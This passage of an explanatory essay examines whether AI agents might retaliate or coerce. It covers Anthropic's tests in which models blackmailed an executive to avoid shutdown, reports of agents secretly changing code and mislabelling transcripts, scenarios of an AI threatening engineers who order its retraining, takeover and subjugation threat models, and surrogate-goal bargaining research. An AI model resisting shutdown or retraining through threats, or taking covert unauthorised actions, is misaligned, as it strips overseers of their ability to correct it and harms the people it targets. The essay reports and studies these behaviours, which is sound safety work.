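Neither scenario is a good test of retaliation. The executive does something the model has reason to oppose, and the model can harm him, but the obvious purpose of harming him is to prevent the shutdown. To test for retaliation, Anthropic could have told the model that the shutdown could no longer be reversed. If the model still exposed the executive's secret, it would have been carrying out a threat that could no longer gain it anything.

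Blackmail was very common in some models. Anthropic's 2026 follow-up, *Teaching Claude why*, reports a rate of up to 96 percent for Claude Opus 4. A common criticism is that the scenario left the models few alternatives. This makes it much harder to predict what they would do in other situations, because a model that blackmails when it has few options might argue its case or ask someone for help if it could. The criticism matters less for judging the models' conduct, since they could always have done nothing and accepted the shutdown.

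Anthropic reports that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has blackmailed anyone in this test. But Anthropic itself doubted Haiku 4.5's results. In a passage Willison quotes from the model's system card, the safety report published with it, Anthropic withheld the full results for its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because the model often said it suspected a test. The company didn't trust the model's behaviour in those scenarios to show what it would do in a real emergency.

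A model can also learn to pass this particular test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented scenarios similar to the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

Other training methods look more promising. Anthropic tried several on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured its average rate of misconduct across scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on examples of a model refusing to misbehave lowered the rate only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the values behind the refusal, the rate fell to 3 percent.

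Anthropic got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. These conversations were very different from the test, so the model is less likely to have memorised the right answer. The result is therefore better evidence that training can change how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations, though a model that recognises a test could still behave differently outside it.

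#### Where the blackmail came from

To explain the blackmail, Anthropic considered whether its safety training had accidentally rewarded bad behaviour or the model had picked the behaviour up earlier, in pre-training, when it learned from a huge body of text. Anthropic now thinks pre-training was largely responsible. Its safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary chat and didn't teach models how to behave when they could use tools.

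Anthropic went further in a statement reported by heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, blaming the blackmail on internet text that portrays AI as evil and self-preserving. Consistent with this explanation, blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent when the company trained a model on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about AIs behaving well. But this training could have improved the model's conduct in general, whatever had caused the blackmail, so the result doesn't show that the internet text was to blame.

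If Anthropic is right, the blackmailing models were imitating machines from fiction. Rathbun's posts look more like an argument between programmers. An agent could therefore learn threats from one kind of text and grievances from another, and filtering out stories about evil AI might do little to prevent the grievances.

### Other misconduct in newer models

In the summer of 2026, Lynch and colleagues ran new simulations with models from six developers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found agents secretly changing code, helping users commit fraud, mislabelling transcripts and coaching people to disclose confidential information. Some agents were doing what a user had asked, while others acted on motives of their own. Lynch and colleagues' examples of these motives are protecting another model, influencing an evaluation and steering a human coworker, and they don't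 include retaliation.

This is only weak evidence that newer models don't retaliate. Lynch and colleagues weren't looking for revenge in particular. They also deliberately searched for striking failures and adjusted the scenarios to the models they were testing, so they warn against using their results to estimate how often such failures happen in real use.

But their method for working out motives would suit the study of retaliation. They look at what a model seemed to believe, which alternatives it had and what it wrote in its reasoning. They treat that reasoning with caution because it may not reflect the real cause. They also check how the model's behaviour changes when they alter the scenario slightly. In Rathbun's case, there is only one incident to examine, and the agent's private reasoning hasn't been released.

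## How do threat models change if an AI may punish rather than eliminate?

A threat model describes who might cause harm, how and why. Developers and governments use threat models to decide what to guard against. In the best-known one for advanced AI, a system pursues a goal that nobody intended, becomes more powerful than its opponents and eliminates anyone who could stop it. An agent that punishes opponents could do serious harm without becoming more powerful than they are. It could also leave people alive in conditions they would hate.

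Whether to expect punishment or elimination depends mostly on how strong the agent is compared with its opponent, so the answer can differ between opponents. A developer may be able to switch an agent off in a minute, while any one of the developer's engineers has savings, a reputation and private messages that the agent could threaten.

### When the AI is weaker

In the cost model, eliminating an opponent takes a weak agent a lot of resources and will probably fail. The agent can't remove the company that runs it, but it might be able to publish the company's secrets or lock its files, so threats and reprisals are more likely than removal. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect such threats to target people directly, such as by revealing private information, or to target AI systems that work for them, such as by hacking those systems to limit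 their resources. If AI improves hacking more than defence, extortion could take fewer resources and become more widespread and harder to detect.

An agent has most to gain by frightening the people who can correct it. Suppose retraining a misbehaving agent is worth 100 to a company but only 1 to the engineer who has to order it, and the agent could do her 20 worth of harm by leaking her messages. She will hold back if she thinks a leak is more than 5 percent likely, even though the company could compensate her in full and still come out far ahead. The company can protect itself by promising that compensation, or by hiding from the agent who ordered the retraining. The volunteer maintainer in the Matplotlib case had neither protection.

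Since a reprisal could get the agent shut down, its threat to retaliate is most believable when it expects to be shut down anyway or has arranged for the harm to happen automatically. Developers should probably cut off an agent's access to files and email before telling it about a correction.

Coercion gives some warning, because the victim has to know about the threat. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI planning to take over would hide its activities until people could no longer interfere. An agent that tries blackmail early might reveal a problem that developers would otherwise have missed. But blackmail gives victims a reason to keep quiet, so developers would need to make it safe for them to report it.

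### When several AIs are about equally strong

Agents of similar strength can deter one another, since each can hurt the others but none can safely eliminate another. The danger comes from threats that fail. Hammond and colleagues point out that giving every agent the goals its owner wants doesn't solve this, because the owners' interests may conflict.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives an example in which two AIs want the same resource. Each can bind its successor to demand 60 percent of it, but needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may therefore bind their successors before either learns of the other's demand, and neither successor can then back down. This is a commitment race, in which each side hurries to commit first and so has less time to check whether committing is safe.

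Automatic retaliation makes such mistakes more dangerous. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack incapacitated its leaders. Hammond and colleagues compare Perimeter with an American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The American system's operators had a minute to override it but trusted it. Keeping a person in charge may therefore achieve little if that person defers to the machine. Having a person in charge may also make the threat less credible, which gives governments a reason to remove them.

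Hammond and colleagues suggest restricting which commitments AI agents can make and designing agents that can renegotiate when circumstances change. They also suggest giving each agent a unique identifier so that it can build a reputation. An agent could still build a reputation for carrying out threats, but only if it accepts the losses from doing so and escapes punishment itself.

People could suffer in these conflicts as hostages as well as bystanders. If one AI cares about people and its rival doesn't, the rival can put pressure on it by threatening people, while the first AI would gain nothing by making the same threat. Building an AI that values human life could therefore give other AIs a reason to threaten people. The AI could protect people by hiding what it values, but it would then struggle to convince anyone, including the people it cares about, to trust it.

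### When one AI is dominant

A dominant agent can easily eliminate an opponent, so it will probably punish instead only if the opponent is still useful, other powerful agents are watching, or the agent is spiteful or bound by an earlier commitment.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect such an AI to be indifferent to people rather than hostile, but they think the likely outcome is still disastrous for humanity. Whatever the AI wanted, it would do better if nobody could shut it down or build a rival, and if it controlled more resources. They also expect it to prefer fast plans in which other agents make few or no important decisions. This counts against coercion, which leaves a decision to the opponent.

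An AI could take away people's ability to interfere without killing them. If it disabled every weapon and controlled every chip factory, it would have eliminated humanity as an opponent while leaving billions of people alive. People would go extinct if the AI then used the land and energy they need. If it wanted their labour, it might keep them alive and punish anyone who resisted. This subjugation could last indefinitely, because nobody would be strong enough to end it.

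Other powerful AIs might not protect people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs that had already agreed to divide the available resources wouldn't want to share them with newcomers. These AIs would then have the same reason as a single AI to stop people from building a rival.

### Would an AI seek that much power?

This prediction relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that survival, resources and other forms of power help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading arguments don't establish the strong version needed to predict a catastrophe. An agent won't necessarily seek power just because power would help it. For example, Thorstad would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare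 and the rule of law. The prediction also requires the agent to seek so much power that it would permanently disempower humanity.

Showing that an AI is misaligned doesn't show that it threatens humanity. An AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but hardly dangerous. To threaten humanity, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it would accept disempowering people to get it. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, an example from computer scientist Stuart Russell. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer in conversation and still behave badly when it has tools and a goal, as in the blackmail simulations.

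Thorstad also criticises a mathematical argument published by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. In its simplest form, an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down. Each room contains several states that the agent can move between, while shutdown is a single state that it can never leave. For any assignment of rewards to these states, at least as many of the possible ways to shuffle the rewards favour entering a room as favour shutting down. This suggests that most goals give an agent reason to avoid shutdown.

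Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless connected states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can't leave once it enters. The same theorem then implies that most reward assignments favour Dreamland. If a sensible agent would see counting sheep as much like being shut down, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour. Thorstad also points out that training doesn't shuffle an agent's values at random. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the numbers were swapped, but that doesn't mean they were lucky not to become one.

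These are good objections to using the theorem as a forecast, but they don't show that training will produce an AI that cares enough about people. Yudkowsky and Soares think current methods produce goals that researchers can hardly predict or shape, whereas Thorstad expects a highly capable system to learn enough about morality to avoid disaster. Much of his evidence concerns whether models understand morality, and it is less clear how much that understanding will determine what they do.

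Thorstad's argument weakens the case for expecting extinction more than the case for expecting extortion. An agent doesn't have to want to rule the world to threaten an engineer, just as many people have threatened a colleague without wanting that. It only has to care more about avoiding retraining than about not hurting her.

### Threats that could be worse than extinction

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes threats as an important source of s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. A threatener has reason to threaten whatever its target most wants to avoid. If the target is an AI that cares about people, a threat carried out against them could be worse than anything an indifferent AI would do by accident. The suffering could last as long as the threatener had the resources to sustain it, and could involve vast numbers of simulated minds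 as well as people.

If such an outcome were a thousand times worse than extinction, it would deserve as much attention as extinction even if it were a thousand times less likely. How much worse it is depends partly on ethics. Someone who thinks that preventing suffering matters most will rank it much further below extinction than someone who also places great value on the happy lives that extinction would prevent.

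An AI seems very unlikely to keep people alive in misery, mainly because only a tiny fraction of the goals it might have involve doing so. Even an AI that used conscious simulations to study human psychology might not keep them for long. Nick Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) that it would discard them once it had nothing more to learn from them.

Blackmail involving people now alive also requires several steps. Developers would have to build an AI that cares about people, and a rival would have to appear before that AI gained control. The rival would have to prefer blackmail to its other options, and the blackmail would have to fail. If each step had a 20 percent chance given the ones before it, the overall chance would be 0.16 percent. If the hostages were simulations, the rival would also have to prove that they could suffer.

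But developers train AI on human writing and human tasks, so its goals won't be a random draw from everything possible, and even a goal that goes wrong may involve people. Spite would make suffering more likely, as would a cruel ruler with an obedient AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, informally estimated a 1 in 30,000 chance, give or take a factor of ten, of a related accident in which an AI maximises the opposite of human values. That accident involves no threat, but some researchers think even a probability this small is worth worrying about when the outcome is so bad.

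### Refusing to give in

An obvious response to extortion is to refuse every threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives an example that helps to compare this with other responses. Alice threatens to run negative advertising about Bob's business unless Bob's AI agent agrees to leave the local market. Suppose Bob would lose 60 and Alice would gain 60 if he left, while Bob would lose 100 and Alice would lose 10 if she ran the advertising. Suppose also that the agent normally gives in 70 percent of the time and that Alice always carries out her threat if it refuses.

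| Response | Alice's expected gain | Bob's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Give in 70 percent of the time | 39 | 72 |
| Never give in, and Alice makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Never give in, but Alice threatens anyway | −10 | 100 |
| Add a surrogate goal | 39 | 42 |
| Both sides agree on a harmless penalty | 42 | 42 |

Refusing is better for Bob than his agent's normal behaviour if the chance that Alice threatens anyway is below 72 percent. She might do so because she hasn't heard about his policy, doesn't believe it or has already committed herself. The policy also removes what she could have gained, so she has a reason to commit before Bob does.

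Refusal becomes riskier as the harm a threat could do increases. If Bob would lose 10,000 from the advertising and nothing else changed, refusing would be better than the surrogate goal in the table only if the chance of Alice threatening anyway were below 0.42 percent, compared with 42 percent under the original numbers.

### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal is one that Bob adds to his agent so that threats can target something harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it the following year. In this example, Bob makes his agent care as much about Alice burning 10 of her own money as about her spending 10 on advertising. She can now threaten to burn the money, and the agent gives in as often as before. If it refuses, she burns her money and Bob loses nothing, but he still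 loses the market whenever the agent gives in.

Alice must believe that the agent cares about the burned money. Even then, both threats are worth 39 to her, so she has no reason to choose the harmless one. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the advertising threat. If it gave in only 65 percent of the time, that threat would be worth 35.5 to Alice, and she would do better by threatening to burn money. But if she hadn't heard about the surrogate goal, Bob's expected loss would rise from 72 to 74.

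Bob may also misjudge how much Alice would lose by making each threat. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) examines this problem, which can arise because only the threatener knows how much a threat would hurt its reputation. If the embarrassment of burning money in public took a further 20 off the value of that threat to Alice, it would be worth only 33 to her, and she would go back to advertising. Bob could make his agent give in to the surrogate threat more often, but if he overdid it, he would attract threats from people who would otherwise have left him alone. A surrogate goal also does little against a spiteful opponent, who wants to hurt Bob and gains nothing from burning money.

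Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 scenarios to test whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal, working with older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Explaining the goal in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning came closest to making a model treat threats against the surrogate goal like ordinary threats, and a method using three separate prompts was a close second. The first prompt checks for a threat against the surrogate goal, the second rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and the third has the model respond to the rewritten version without any mention of the surrogate goal. If the model saw the surrogate goal, it might refuse more often because it knew that nobody would get hurt.

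The three-prompt method had fewer side effects than fine-tuning. When the scenario involved burning money but no threat, the method changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percent, compared with about 9 percent for fine-tuning. But the models could only give in or refuse. A real agent could also fight back, perhaps by running positive advertising, and there is no obvious equivalent when the threat is to burn money. The experiment also didn't test whether anyone making threats would switch to the surrogate.

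### Changing the game for both sides

Surrogate goals are a special case of *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every side at least as well off, however the bargaining goes. In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) imagine people who let representatives play a game for them. Before the game starts, the people agree to change their representatives' instructions, for example by ruling out some moves or telling the representatives to value outcomes differently.

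Bob and Alice could agree that their agents will treat an entry in a shared log as a loss of 10 for Alice and 100 for Bob. The agents would bargain as before, but neither Alice nor Bob would actually lose anything when a threat failed. Alice's expected gain would rise from 39 to 42, and Bob's expected loss would fall from 72 to 42. They don't have to agree on how often Bob's agent would have given in, because neither would be worse off however often it did.

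*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) applies the idea to a version of Chicken in which a collision gives each side a payoff of −9. The players first commit to letting the result of a symbolic game with the same choices decide what they do in the real one. If both dare in the symbolic game, they have a 5 in 12 chance of a real collision, and otherwise both swerve and get 3. Each side's average payoff is then −2 instead of −9. The players also commit to payments and concessions that turn every payoff *v* into 0.5*v* + 2.5. This leaves the best payoff, 5, unchanged and raises all the others. Because the payoffs keep the same order and relative spacing, both players should make the same choices as before.

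*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds a similar rule into programs. If the programs' usual moves would lead to an inefficient conflict, they switch to an outcome that is better for both. This might help the two AIs that each demand 60 percent, as long as both adopted the rule before committing to their demands.

If several improvements are available, the two sides may disagree about which to adopt. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that letting the players pay each other made improvements available much more often, but also tended to make it harder to agree on one. Both sides must also be able to make binding agreements and trust that their agents will bargain as they would have otherwise.

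These agreements best suit AIs of similar strength, since both have something to lose if a threat fails. A developer that can switch off a weaker AI may see no reason to bargain with it. A dominant AI that doesn't care about people has no need to threaten them, so neither a surrogate goal nor a policy of refusal would protect them.
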